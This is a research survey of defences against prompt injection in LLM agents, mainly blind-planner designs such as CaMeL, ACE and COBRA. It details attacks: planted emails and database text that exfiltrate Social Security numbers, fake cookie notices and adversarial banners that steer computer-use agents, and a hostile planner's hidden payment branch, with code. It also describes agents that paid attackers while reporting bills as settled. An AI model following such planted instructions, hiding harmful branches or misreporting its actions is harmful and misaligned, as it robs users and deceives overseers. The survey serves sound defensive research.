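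The monitor refuses any payment to an account that is not on the approved list, without asking the user. A hostile email could therefore cause an incorrect payment to an approved vendor, but not a payment to the criminal. The rule also blocks payments to a genuine new supplier until an administrator adds it to the list.

Enforcing labels reduces utility. Girrens and Wang found that it cut SPA's utility on AgentDojo from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because the checks rejected plans that used tool outputs in sensitive actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its utility on AgentDojo's banking tasks. These losses are plausible because many ordinary requests, such as paying a bill, involve acting on outside information.

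It is therefore important to check whether a published result for CaMeL was obtained with its rules in place. Peters-Gill et al. and Foerster et al. both tested it without them, so their utility figures don't reflect any utility lost by enforcing the rules, and their security results apply to an agent without that protection.

Someone also has to write the rules, and Girrens and Wang point out that CaMeL's protection depends on each tool's rule being correct and complete. Rules are easiest to write for tools with a clear purpose, such as `send_money`. Foerster and colleagues study agents that operate a computer by clicking on the screen. For these agents, the same `click` command might log in or delete data, depending on what is at the given coordinates, and a rule that checks only the coordinates cannot distinguish between the two.

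Even with good rules, the labels may be wrong. Garby and colleagues show that CaMeL can miss information that passes through a branch the program does not take. Suppose a program sets `rich` and `tmp` to true. If the user's secret bank balance is above some threshold, it sets `tmp` to false. Then, if `tmp` is still true, it sets `rich` to false. At the end, `rich` is true only if the balance is high, so its value reveals secret information. But in that case the program skips the line that changes `rich`, and CaMeL never marks `rich` as secret. The program can then email an outsider only if `rich` is true, and the outsider who receives the email can infer that the balance is high.

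A stranger's email cannot add those lines to a blind planner's program, so this gap matters most if the planner is compromised or writes such code by accident. Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents that closes the gap, and proved in Lean that the labels work for every program in the language. The proof does not cover what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in the language, with its label checks always on, resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Its utility was about the same as that of CaMeL with its policy checks off.

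## Which planted instructions does blindness stop, and what still gets through?

The control flow guarantee holds only if nothing from the environment enters the planner's prompt. Many multi-agent systems divide the work but don't meet this condition. Their planner, usually called an orchestrator, splits the user's request into subtasks, gives them to specialised agents and reads each reply before deciding what to do next. Even if the orchestrator never opens an email or a web page, another agent's reply can include text written by a stranger, which then enters the orchestrator's prompt.

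### Planners that read their executors' reports

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) attacked several multi-agent frameworks. When the agents ran on GPT-4o, planted web content led the systems to run an attacker's code in 58% to 90% of trials, and in every trial for some configurations. The attacks could succeed even if the individual agents refused harmful actions. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems.

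*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025 in a simulated office assistant. An orchestrator sent questions about employees to a database agent and could ask a notification agent to send emails. The database had a public table and a private one containing Social Security numbers. The database agent could open the private table only for users authorized to see it. The attacker was not authorized but could add text to the public table.

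The attack began when an authorised user asked a harmless question, such as which department Mark works in. The database agent read the planted text, fetched the private numbers and returned them with a request to email them to an outside address. If the orchestrator complied, the notification agent sent the email.

Naik and colleagues ran each model 3,000 times, using ten attacks in two versions. When the attacker did not know how the database was organised, GPT-4.1-mini leaked the numbers about once every 7 to 9 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash once every 14 to 20, and GPT-4.1 once every 34 to 56. o4-mini leaked them once in all its runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. Even at a rate of one in 500, a company where 100 people each ask one question a day could have a leak within five days.

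A strong orchestrator did not protect the system on its own. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini in the other roles, the system leaked the numbers once every 6 to 16 questions. GPT-4.1-mini had paraphrased the planted instruction, so Claude received a request with no obvious sign of an attack. With GPT-4.1-mini as the orchestrator and Claude in the other roles, four of the six settings produced no leaks, and the worst produced one in 84 questions.

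A blind planner would have stopped the email, because its plan for the question about Mark would have no step for sending one. But Naik and colleagues also tested planted text that told the database agent to copy the private data into the public table. GPT-4.1-mini did this once every 12 to 42 questions when it worked without an orchestrator. A blind planner above it would not help, because the whole attack happens inside one executor that reads untrusted text and can write to the database.

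Peters-Gill and colleagues deal with this by giving every agent in the hierarchy its own blind planner. Their software keeps untrusted data out of the instructions that one agent's planner sends to the next. Replacing each call to another agent with that agent's plan then produces a single plan for the whole system that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

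A defence can score well against a fixed set of attacks by recognising their wording. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a language model as an attacker that rewrites its planted text over six rounds. After each attempt, the model receives only the number of times the text worked. It isn't told which defence the agent uses.

They tested ten defences on 389 cases from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel tasks. The table shows their results for GPT-4o-mini (2024) and GPT-5.4-mini (2026). Each attack column gives the success rate of AgentDojo's stock attack, then that of the adaptive attack. Utility is the task success rate without an attack.

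| Defence | Method | GPT-4o-mini: attacks | GPT-4o-mini: utility | GPT-5.4-mini: attacks | GPT-5.4-mini: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6%, 52.4% | 66.7% | 6.9%, 8.7% | 77.2% |
| Reminder | Warns the model before each tool output | 39.3%, 40.4% | 68.4% | 0.8%, 2.1% | 80.7% |
| Spotlighting | Marks tool outputs as data | 51.7%, 46.8% | 59.6% | 3.1%, 5.4% | 70.2% |
| PromptGuard | Removes sentences that a classifier flags | 54.2%, 49.4% | 63.2% | 3.6%, 5.1% | 84.2% |
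| PIGuard | Removes sentences that a classifier flags | 0.0%, 28.0% | 43.9% | 0.0%, 5.1% | 47.4% |
| ProtectAI | Removes sentences that a classifier flags | 7.2%, 15.4% | 47.4% | 3.1%, 2.8% | 50.9% |
| DataFilter | Has a model remove planted instructions | 12.6%, 33.4% | 64.9% | 0.8%, 4.6% | 71.9% |
| Progent | Limits tool calls to a policy based on the request | 8.2%, 7.7% | 63.2% | 1.8%, 1.5% | 73.7% |
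| DRIFT | Checks tool calls against a planned sequence | 2.6%, 6.4% | 49.1% | 0.3%, 1.0% | 50.9% |
| ROPE | Blocks sensitive arguments that come from untrusted content | 6.4%, 4.4% | 59.6% | 0.5%, 1.8% | 66.7% |
| CaMeL | Blind planner, with rules on where arguments come from | 0.0%, 0.0% | 26.3% | 1.8%, 1.8% | 52.6% |

Some adaptive rates are lower than the stock rates because the search had to return a new text. A real attacker could use whichever text worked better, old or new.

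PIGuard blocked every stock attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28% of the adaptive attacks, so testing only with fixed attacks can be misleading. CaMeL, tested here with its rules switched on, did much better. No attack on the banking or Slack tasks succeeded with any of the five models tested, and CaMeL's few failures were all on travel tasks.

Ma and colleagues attribute the strength of CaMeL and ROPE to their limits on where tool arguments may come from. Developers can retrain a classifier on the latest attacks, but the attacker can then repeat the search and find wording that the new version misses. A check on an argument's origin does not depend on wording. The explanation is convincing, although several of the same researchers also designed ROPE. It does not show how much of CaMeL's security comes from its blind planner, because the tests did not separate the planner's effect from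 that of the limits.

The choice is less clear on the newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. The adaptive attack succeeded in eight cases against a simple reminder and in seven against CaMeL, while the reminder left utility 28 percentage points higher. This does not make the reminder as secure as CaMeL, because it works only as long as the model follows it, and six rounds of search is a small effort for an attacker. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers with full knowledge of a defence and ample resources defeated most prompt-based and filter-based defences more than 90% of the time. That work did not test designs like CaMeL.

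Ma and colleagues did not test CaMeL on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, because CaMeL would have needed extensive new rules. They note that AgentDyn's developers had already tested CaMeL there and reported zero successful attacks and zero utility for every model.

The risk also depends on how much the user leaves to outside content. With no defence, the stock attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 43.3% of cases where the user specified everything, 63.9% where details such as the payee came from outside, and 87.5% where the user left the choice of action open. In an open request, the user might ask the agent to do everything on a to-do list at some web address. Only four of the 57 user tasks were open in this way, so the 87.5% figure is uncertain.

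A blind planner is safe from an attack hidden in that to-do list, but it also cannot write a useful plan for the genuine tasks, because they are in the same untrusted text. Foerster and colleagues call this a fundamental limit of keeping planning separate from the data.

### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Attack success rates cover only the attacks someone tried. Dongol asks what the worst possible model could reveal, and proves the answers using the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Dongol's standard, relative security, compares the agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted content. Requiring that an outsider learn nothing about the user's data would be too strict, because people often want an agent to share some of it.

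Suppose that the user's secrets are σ₁ in one run and σ₂ in another, and that the attacker sends the same content both times. If the attacker observes different things, the agent has leaked the difference between σ₁ and σ₂. The agent is relatively secure if, for every pair of secrets:

agent leaks (σ₁, σ₂) ⇒ reference leaks (σ₁, σ₂)

The reference has to start with the same stored data and read the same secrets. But the attacker may send it different content, which lets the definition accept disclosures the user intended.

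One agent that passes is allowed to send Alice's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker sends an email that tells the agent to send the calendar but doesn't ask for a meeting, and the agent obeys. The agent still passes because the attacker could have obtained the same calendar from the reference by asking for a meeting.

If the agent also holds a private reset code, it fails when a planted instruction gets it to include the code in its reply. The reference never sends the code, whatever email it receives.

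The definition can accept an agent that leaks more than the plan allows. Suppose a plan lets an outsider guess a secret and reveals only whether the guess is right. An injected agent that sends the entire secret still passes, because for any two secrets, some guess would tell them apart. Dongol gives a stricter version that rejects this agent. A monitor that blocks everything also passes, so anyone using the definition has to measure utility separately.

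Dongol's verdicts on agents with blind planners depend on whether the data is labelled. Without labels, the agent fails because the perception model's answer can carry private notes to the attacker. With labels and a monitor that refuses to send private values, the agent passes no matter how the perception model behaves, provided the attacker cannot see refused requests. However, the monitor also refuses to send the honest reply.

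In another case, the plan sends the attacker either a 1 or a 0, depending on the perception model's answer. Both numbers are public, so the monitor allows them. But a planted instruction can make the answer depend on the private notes, so the attacker learns something about the notes from which number arrives. The agent leaks this information without sending a private value or departing from its plan. CaMeL's strict mode is designed to close this channel by also labelling values according to the conditions that control them.

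### Altered arguments

Relative security covers leaks. A follow-up paper, *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026), applies the same comparison to actions. An agent has relative integrity if an attacker can cause only sequences of trusted inputs and actions that the reference could also produce from the same trusted inputs.

Dongol illustrates this with a request to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. The reference makes one payment, using the payee and amount on the invoice. An agent fails if it obeys an instruction to make an extra payment of £1,000 to Mallory or to delete Bob's email. But it passes if it obeys an instruction to change the payee to Mallory, because the reference would have paid Mallory if the invoice had named her.

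This is a reasonable way to measure what obeying planted instructions adds, but a pass does not mean the user's money is safe. Dongol says that if an attack works equally well on the reference, the weakness is in the reference and should be fixed there, for example in the plan. Here the weakness is that the plan takes the payee from an email.

AutoDojo includes a similar attack. The user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file that the attacker has altered. PIGuard reduced the stock attack to a harmless fragment. The adaptive attack looked like an ordinary bill with updated payment details and contained no explicit instruction, so PIGuard passed it on unchanged. GPT-4o-mini paid the attacker and reported the bill as settled.

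As in the invoice program, a blind planner would not have stopped this payment without a rule about the account number. CaMeL, configured with its rules, let no banking attack through, but it could greatly reduce utility. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash, its utility on banking tasks was 37.5%, compared with 93.8% for the undefended agent. ROPE also let no banking attack through, and its utility was 81.2%. Limits on arguments therefore do not have to reduce utility as much as CaMeL did in this test.

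### Branch steering

Branch steering, in which a false observation sends the run down a branch already in the plan, is a particular problem for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Foerster and colleagues built CaMeL-NOVA, a version of CaMeL for such agents. Before acting, its plans use a perception model to identify what is on the screen, compare the result with what the planner expected, and choose a branch. Because the planner cannot see the screen, it must prepare for many possibilities. The average plan has about 40 branches, ten times as many as a CaMeL plan for AgentDojo, and roughly half its steps are fallbacks that a given run never uses.

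Those fallbacks help the agent cope with surprises, but each one also gives an attacker another answer to falsify. Foerster and colleagues assume that the attacker controls part of a web page, such as an advertisement, knows the user's task and can roughly predict the plan. The plan is often easy to predict because many plans share routines. For example, almost any web-browsing plan includes steps to find and dismiss a cookie notice.

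Their first attack exploits that routine by placing a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. When the plan calls for locating the cookie notice, the perception model returns the location of the fake one. The agent clicks it and lands on the attacker's website. Control flow integrity holds throughout because the planner wrote the instruction to click on a cookie notice.

The attack also worked in several stages. Some sites check where the advertisements they host lead, so the researchers first sent the agent to a harmless site that did not check. A second fake notice there took it to the attacker's page. They could also place the first fake notice on a page that the agent would visit later in the task. The plan handles every cookie notice in the same way, and the planner cannot tell the agent which page it should be on because the planner never sees any pages.

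The second attack uses an image. The researchers slightly altered the pixels of a banner on a medicines website to change the output of the perception model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B. The model was supposed to locate a link to a database of natural products, but it returned the location of a link to a particular drug, with the explanation that the drug was a natural product. Calculating the pixel changes required the model's weights, which are public. The demonstration used a small model from 2025, so it does not show how often such an attack would work against a proprietary one.

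### Checking the perception model's answers

Foerster and colleagues tested two defences that use a second source to look for errors. In DOM Consistency, another model compares the proposed click with the DOM, the browser's structured description of the page. In Multi-Modal Consensus, an independent model checks the answer against both the screenshot and the original instruction.

DOM Consistency stopped the fake cookie notice in simple Google banners, because the DOM labelled that part of the page as an advertisement. It failed with HTML5 banners, which let advertisers supply their own page code. In those banners, the fake notice replaced the advertisement label, so the checker was relying on DOM content that the attacker had written.

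Multi-Modal Consensus had difficulty telling fake cookie notices from real ones without disrupting legitimate tasks. People could see that the fake notice was inside an advertisement, but it took considerable effort to get the checking model to do the same. The image attack got past this defence even when the researchers prioritised security and accepted many false alarms, and it also got past the version that used the DOM. The banner looked like random noise, and the perception model's answer gave a plausible reason for choosing a real link, so neither looked suspicious to the checker.

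To study the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms, the researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check the DOM and GPT-5 to check screenshots. They ran the cookie attack ten times and counted false alarms on 17 ordinary tasks. Checkers told to look for a narrow type of attack raised a limited number of false alarms but missed other types. With broader instructions, they caught more attacks but significantly reduced utility. The samples are too small for precise rates, but one would expect this pattern when genuine and fake cookie notices look alike.

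Adding the second check, Multi-Modal Consensus, also raised CaMeL-NOVA's token use from 1.88 to 6.57 times that of an undefended agent.

### How much does confinement to the plan help?

Foerster and colleagues reply that isolation still limits attackers to actions in the plan. Some plans are also much harder to exploit than others. Misdirecting a routine click takes one false answer, while misusing a plan for a bank transfer may take several that are consistent with each other.

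The size of this benefit depends on how specific the planned actions are. An attacker can do little with a payment limited to approved suppliers, but much more when the plan is to click wherever the perception model points. Once a false click has taken the agent to the attacker's website, the attacker controls everything the perception model reads there, which makes further false answers easier to arrange.

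Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, found that blindness helps little against branch steering. Their benchmark has 101 tasks in nine domains. On the 74 attack configurations run against both agents, branch steering succeeded 90.5% of the time against ReAct, an ordinary agent loop, and 87.8% of the time against CaMeL-NOVA, a difference of two cases. The benchmark focuses on branch steering, so it does not measure how many other planted instructions CaMeL-NOVA would block that ReAct might obey.

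Zingrillo and colleagues also propose a defence called COBRA, which keeps the branching plan but limits the parameters and destinations each branch may use before the run starts. For example, a plan might still include a step to dismiss a cookie notice, but a limit on destinations could prevent that step from taking the agent to an unknown website. On the same benchmark, COBRA reduced the attack success rate to 0%, with 97% utility on tasks without an attack.

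COBRA's designers obtained this result on a benchmark they built for this problem, so it needs testing against attackers who adapt to the defence. It does fit AutoDojo's finding that limits on arguments hold up better than trying to recognise hostile content. Such limits should work best when the planner can name the acceptable destinations in advance, as it can for a payment to a known supplier. They will be harder to write for a request such as finding a cheap hotel, where the right website may be unknown to the planner.

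## What harm can a compromised planner still do through its executors?

Limits on destinations protect the user only if somebody trustworthy sets them. A compromised planner can add the attacker's website to its list of acceptable destinations or order a payment to the attacker. Keeping emails out of its prompt does not help if the fault lies in its training or in trusted input.

### What a hostile planner loses

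If the inbox never enters a blind planner's prompt, the planner cannot read a password there and copy it into its output, where the company hosting the model might see it. *PlanTwin* (2026) protects privacy this way when the planner runs in the cloud, giving it a restricted description of the user's local data instead of the data itself.

A compromised planner that cannot see the user's data also cannot use it to choose targets. A planner that read the user's email might notice that a house purchase was due to complete on Friday and wait to divert the deposit. A blind planner asked to pay an invoice would not know about the purchase. If the planner has to write its whole plan in a single shot, it also cannot react to events. For example, if the bank refuses a payment, the planner never finds out and cannot try a smaller amount.

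A compromised planner can act only by sending steps to executors. *ACE*, a design by Li, Mallick and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, enforces this with ordinary software isolation. The process that runs the plan sits in a container without access to files. It can exchange messages only with an orchestrator, which starts each app with the permissions it needs.

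The planner can still order any action that its executors will perform. The executors act with the user's authority, like Hardy's confused deputy, and an executor that is an ordinary program will carry out any well-formed step. *Parallax* (2026), a design that treats every agent as untrusted, covers the threat that a compromised parent agent may write tasks that cause its child agents to do harm. In *Unvalidated Trust*, Schwarz (2025) calls it "trust inheritance" when one component accepts another's output without checking it.

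A compromised planner can steal a secret without reading it. It can write a plan that fetches the inbox, stores it as $VAR1 and sends $VAR1 to an address the planner supplied. Whoever owns that address then receives the entire inbox.

### How executors supply the missing sight

Plans may branch on observations, so a compromised planner can write "if the balance exceeds £10,000, send £9,000 to this account". The interpreter reads the balance and takes the matching branch, so the effect is the same as if the planner had had access to the balance when it wrote the plan.

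A perception model extends this to information that is harder to express as a number. The plan can use it to check whether any email mentions a house purchase, and to find out when the money is due and who is expecting it. Later steps can then use the answers. The executors can therefore restore much of what the planner lost, by finding targets for it and carrying out reactions it prepared in advance.

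If a planner that could see had a complete strategy, with a next action for everything it might observe, a blind planner could write the same strategy as nested conditions. The plan could get long, since ten yes-or-no questions in a row would give up to 1,024 paths, but few harmful plans need nearly that many. Variables can carry an account number or an entire inbox without the planner having to list the possible values. ACE's planning language also allows `while` loops, so a plan could repeat a check until some event occurred, unless a time limit stopped it.

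Let *E* be the set of action sequences that the executors will carry out, and *C* the set that the checks allow. Then, for any planner:

harms the planner can cause through its executors ⊆ *E* ∩ *C*

This bound does not depend on what the planner sees. Being able to see helps the planner pick the most damaging sequence in the set and recover from mistakes, but it does not add any sequences to the set.

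A blind planner may do much less harm than the bound allows. It has to anticipate what its executors will find, and if it guesses a file's location wrongly, its plan may do no harm. The plan language can also limit harm, since an action selector that picks one of a few fixed actions cannot express a condition such as "if the balance exceeds X". Blindness therefore probably reduces the harm from a clumsy or opportunistic planner, but it is a poor basis for a worst-case guarantee because a planner that anticipates well can still do almost as much harm as one that sees the data.

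Some recent designs base their guarantees on the executors and checks alone. Under *AGENTCAP* (2026), a compromised agent can use only the authority in the capabilities it holds, whatever the model proposes. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) makes no assumptions about the model's reasoning. Both papers acknowledge that their protection depends on the quality of the policy. If a policy allows an unsafe payment, neither system will stop it.

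The same argument applies to backdoors. The trigger may be something in the environment, such as a particular file in a directory (*Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, 2025). A blind planner never sees the file, but it could be trained to write plans that tell the executor to check for the file and take a harmful action if it exists.

A single-shot plan gives defenders an advantage here. A planner that sees the directory can behave normally until the file appears, but a blind planner has to include the suspicious branch in advance, even in runs where the file turns out to be absent. Anyone inspecting its plans therefore has many chances to find the branch.

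### A hostile planner and the invoice

Suppose the user again asks the agent to pay the invoice that arrived by email today, and the executors accept any payment. A hostile planner could add a few lines to the ordinary program:

```
balance = get_balance("current")                      # trusted
if balance > 10000:                                   # trusted condition
    send_money(source="current",                      # trusted argument
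               to="an account the planner chose",     # trusted argument
               amount=9000)                           # trusted argument
```

The rest of the program could pay the real invoice and report success, so the user would have no immediate reason to check the account.

Every value in these lines counts as trusted because no outsider influenced it. The rule against taking a payment's recipient or amount from untrusted data would therefore allow the theft, but it would block the legitimate invoice, whose details come from an outsider. Such rules protect a trustworthy planner from outsiders but do not help when the planner itself supplies the bad value.

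Labels that protect secrets work better against a hostile planner, because they come from the data and the tools. In ACE, each app is cleared for certain kinds of information, and software checks the finished plan before any app runs. One example plan loads the user's bank details and passes them to an email app cleared only for personal information. The software rejects this plan regardless of who wrote it or why. It also tracks secrets through branches, so a plan cannot evade the check by sending a 1 or a 0 depending on the secret.

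This protection assigns clearances to apps rather than recipients, so an email app cleared for financial data could send it to anyone. Li and colleagues also give no formal guarantee that the analysis is sound for their version of Python.

The next case adds a payee list like the one in *Trident*'s caterer example, which allows one payment of at most $5,000 to one of three approved vendors. The table compares the outcomes of several harmful plans.

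| What the plan orders | Unrestricted executors | With the payee list |
|---|---|---|
| Send $9,000 to the planner's chosen account | The money goes to the attacker | The gate refuses |
| Pay an approved vendor $5,000 for a $400 invoice | The user overpays by $4,600 | The user overpays by $4,600 |
| Skip the payment and report that it went through | The bill goes unpaid | The bill goes unpaid |
| Forward the inbox to an outside address | The attacker gets the emails | The attacker gets the emails |

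The list blocks the most profitable theft, even though it gives no information about the planner's aims. The overpayment can probably be recovered because it went to a known supplier. A further rule could require the amount to match the invoice. Stopping the leak requires a separate rule for email.

Matching the amount would also prevent a plan from leaking data through the size of a payment. A payment of up to $5,000 can take 500,000 values in cents, which is more than enough to encode any of the 10,000 four-digit PINs. If one of the vendors were working with the attacker, a plan could convert a PIN from the user's emails into an amount and pay it to that vendor without breaking any rule about payees or limits.

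The list also has to apply to the account number that reaches the bank. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes a payment that a gate approves for "merchant 9" before another component looks up the merchant's account number. If that component is compromised, it can substitute the attacker's account. The paper's system requires signed evidence from a trusted directory that the number belongs to the approved merchant.

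The planner must also have no way to change the list of approved payees. If an executor has a tool for adding payees, a compromised planner can have it add the attacker and then pay them. The guarantee in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* does not cover such cases because it assumes that the policy does not let an agent modify it.

Dividing the executors more finely does not solve the problem by itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) puts the highest risk where a single model call combines access to secrets with either uncontrolled authority or a way to send data out. Even if one executor reads the inbox and another sends mail, a compromised planner can pass the first one's output to the second, so the system also needs rules about what may travel between them.

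### Attacks on planners and attacks on executors

The available experiments suggest that attacking a planner can do at least as much damage as attacking an executor. *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two using a benchmark built from 84 AgentDojo user tasks. The planner breaks the request into subtasks, and an executor carries them out with tools. The planner can also inspect the environment and replan, so it is not separated from perception.

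The researchers added harmful instructions at different points to try to make the system do things such as set up recurring payments to the attacker. The table shows attack success rates for two combinations of models from 2025.

| Where the attacker's text went | GPT-5-mini planner, GPT-5-nano executor | Gemini 2.5 Flash in both roles |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's first input | 82.0% | 88.6% |
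| The planner's message to the executor | 60.6% | 85.4% |
| The executor's report to the planner | 76.1% | 77.9% |
| The planner's system prompt | 84.4% | 85.2% |
| The executor's system prompt | 70.9% | 85.2% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that attacks on the planner are more effective because they distort how the whole task is divided, while attacks on the executor usually corrupt only one part. The GPT results fit this explanation, with a gap of about 21 percentage points between the first two rows. With Gemini the gap is only three points, and for system prompts there is none. The choice of model therefore matters as much as the choice of target. But when attacks aimed to leak private data through the system prompt, Gemini also did worse with the planner as the target (76.8% against 63.2%).

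The comparison has two further limits. The success rate records whether an attack achieved its one goal, so it does not measure whether a compromised planner does more damage per attack. The researchers also count the executor's report as an attack on the executor, although the planner reads that report and a blind planner would never receive it.

Even a blind planner has to read its system prompt, and *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how an attacker could tamper with it. People often pay outside specialists to write system prompts, and a dishonest specialist could include an instruction that takes effect only when a trigger appears in the user's request.

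### PlanFlip and critics built on the same model

In *PlanFlip*, published in July 2026, Wang attacked the planner before it had written anything, using planted text that imitated retrieved documents or tool outputs. The text replaced the goal, reordered its priorities, supplied false facts or gave the planner a different role. Wang tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on four tasks with simulated tools, in 3,479 runs. In each run, the same model served as planner, executor and critic, the component that judges whether the plan still matches the user's goal.

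The reported attack success rate was 68% for GPT-5, 57% for Qwen-Plus and 41% for Grok-3. It was no more than 5% for any attack on GPT-4o, and zero for Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1. Wang concludes that more capable models are more vulnerable.

The attack success rates don't show which planners were most easily misled, because Wang counts an attack as successful when the critic labels the plan "drifted" or "unsafe". The 68% for GPT-5 is therefore the share of attacked plans that its critic caught. A low rate can mean that the planner resisted the attacks or that the critic missed the changes.

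GPT-4o's critic missed real changes to the plans. It approved at least 95% of the attacked plans for every type of attack, although the attacks had changed many of the steps. Judges built on other models scored agreement with the user's goal at 1.00 for plans without an attack and 0.80 for attacked plans that the critic had approved.

Wang attributes this to a blind spot that the planner and critic share because they are the same model. This is plausible, but the evidence from the second model, Llama, is mixed. In the detailed results, Llama caught between 30% and 100% of attacked plans when asked to criticise its own plans, depending on the attack, but the main text gives the rate as zero. Llama was also one of the two judges that scored Llama's plans.

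Wang proposes comparing the plan with one from a different model and raising an alarm if they differ too much. This check caught 71% to 89% of attacked GPT-4o plans for three of the four attacks and 43% for the other. It also flagged every attacked DeepSeek-R1 plan, even though, by Wang's measure, the attacks had not changed those plans at all. Two models can write different plans even when neither is attacked, so the detection rates mean little without a count of false alarms.

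A blind planner would not receive Wang's planted documents unless the user pasted one into the request or the software loaded it from memory. The result for critics is more relevant to planners that acquired a backdoor or a bad goal in training, because a critic built on the same model may have the same fault. Using a different model for the critic avoids that overlap, though the two models could still make similar mistakes.

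### When app descriptions mislead the planner

Li and colleagues showed how a malicious app description can mislead the planner in IsolateGPT, an earlier system that runs each app in isolation but trusts app descriptions during planning. A user with two ride apps installed asked for the fare between two streets. The description of one app, QuickRide, contained an instruction to leave out its competitor, MetroHail. The planner followed it, and the user saw only QuickRide's fare.

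ACE avoids this by planning in two stages. First, an abstract planner receives the user's request and, optionally, a trusted description of the setting, but no information about which apps are installed. It writes a program that calls placeholder apps, such as one that loads a document and one that summarises text. A second model then determines which installed apps can replace each placeholder. It checks each pairing separately, so one app's description cannot affect whether the system accepts another app. The choice of app cannot change the order of steps or the conditions in the program.

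The researchers tested ACE with models from 2024 and 2025. In 1,054 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark, no planted instruction caused the attacker's app to run. In 2,000 trials from Agent Security Bench, the attacker's app ran three times. Each time, the system chose the app because its description suited the user's task, and the planted instruction did not affect the choice.

Li and colleagues reasonably do not count those three as successful injections. But these cases do show that, even with abstract planning, a malicious app with an honest-looking description can still get into the plan. It then becomes a compromised executor, with whatever data and permissions that step provides.

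### Has anyone tested a hostile blind planner?

PEAR, PlanFlip and ACE's evaluation all concern text that an attacker supplies, and none starts with a planner that has harmful aims of its own. Li and colleagues call the abstract planner ACE's most privileged and trusted component, and say they isolate the process running its plans mainly to contain faulty code. *Kaer* (2026), a November design that lets planners revise their plans safely, also lists the planner among its trusted components.

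Research on backdoors comes closer to testing a hostile planner. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, January 2026) tested attacks on the planning, memory and tool stages of ordinary agents. One planning attack made coding agents take destructive actions, such as deleting a database, while appearing to write correct code. It succeeded in 51% of triggered cases with GPT-5-mini and 1% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. On web tasks, where success meant making the agent do things such as buy the wrong item, the same attack succeeded 97% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The attack does not need access to the model's weights, so these rates do not measure a backdoor from training. They do not measure a blind planner either, because the agents saw their environment and reread their earlier plans.

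*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports what may be the closest test. The researchers assumed that the model writing code for their system, TACIT, could be fully cooperating with an attacker. Secret files reach the model's programs inside a wrapper. The programs can transform the contents only with functions that have no side effects, and if they print the contents, the model receives only asterisks. A compiler checks the code before it runs and rejects any that breaks these rules. Only the secrets are hidden from the model, which can still read ordinary files and results.

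The researchers gave the system 11 malicious requests, such as listing all the API keys in a secret directory. Neither of the two models tested leaked anything with the wrappers in place, but without them Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in two cases and MiniMax M2.5 in eight. The system could still do useful work with the wrappers. On ordinary tasks with planted attacks, utility was 99.2% for Claude and 90.0% for MiniMax.

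This supports the view that restricting what code can do is effective even when the model cooperates with an attacker. However, the sample is small, the hostile goal came from the request rather than from a hidden aim in the models, and some models may have declined to try. The test also checked only for secrets in the agent's output, so it provides no evidence about payments or deletions. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that a program could still leak a little information through its timing.

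Zheng and Yang assume a compromised planner in all 2,560 of their attacks, which cover 32 types of fault in four settings. Their full system allowed no harmful effects, while the best version with some checks missing allowed them in 65.6% of attacks. The attacks were scripted proposals rather than the output of a model trying to get past the checks. They test whether the checks work as designed, and Zheng and Yang say the results do not estimate how often real attacks would succeed. They also note that a malicious planner could still give bad advice or refuse to do its job.

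None of these studies tested a misaligned or backdoored model as a blind planner. A direct test would give a model a hidden harmful aim and run it both as a blind planner and in an ordinary agent loop, with the same executors and checks. If the argument about branches is right, the blind planner should achieve that aim less often but still be able to cause most of the same kinds of harm.

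## Do executors notice when their subtasks serve a harmful goal?

An executor that is a language model has usually had safety training, so, unlike an ordinary program, it can refuse a step. If executors reliably refused harmful steps, a user might not need to trust the planner.

An executor may receive only part of the task, which makes a harmful goal hard to notice. Suppose a hostile planner sends a payment executor an instruction to transfer $9,000 from the current account to a certain account number. People make payments like this every day, and the instruction doesn't show that the user asked the agent to pay somebody else $400.

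Several research groups have measured how refusals change when one component splits a task and others carry out the parts. None set out to study blind planners, and most of their planners could see the screen or read the executors' reports, so the results are evidence about splitting tasks and only indirect evidence about blinding the planner.

### Harmless requests in risky settings

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai et al., 2026) introduced OS-BLIND, a benchmark of 300 computer tasks in which the user's request is harmless but carrying it out leads to harm. In one task, the user asks the agent to follow the steps in an email saying an account is frozen, using a security code saved on the desktop. The email is a phishing attempt, and the code is the recovery phrase for a cryptocurrency wallet.

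Claude 4.5 Sonnet (2025) had an attack success rate of 73.0% when working alone. In CoAct-1, an orchestrator assigns subtasks to an operator that clicks and types. With GPT-5 as the orchestrator and Claude as the operator, the rate was 92.7%. With Claude in both roles it was 90.7%, so the switch to GPT-5 explains little of the rise. These rates count a task as harmful if any of three runs caused harm, so they are higher than the rate for a single run.

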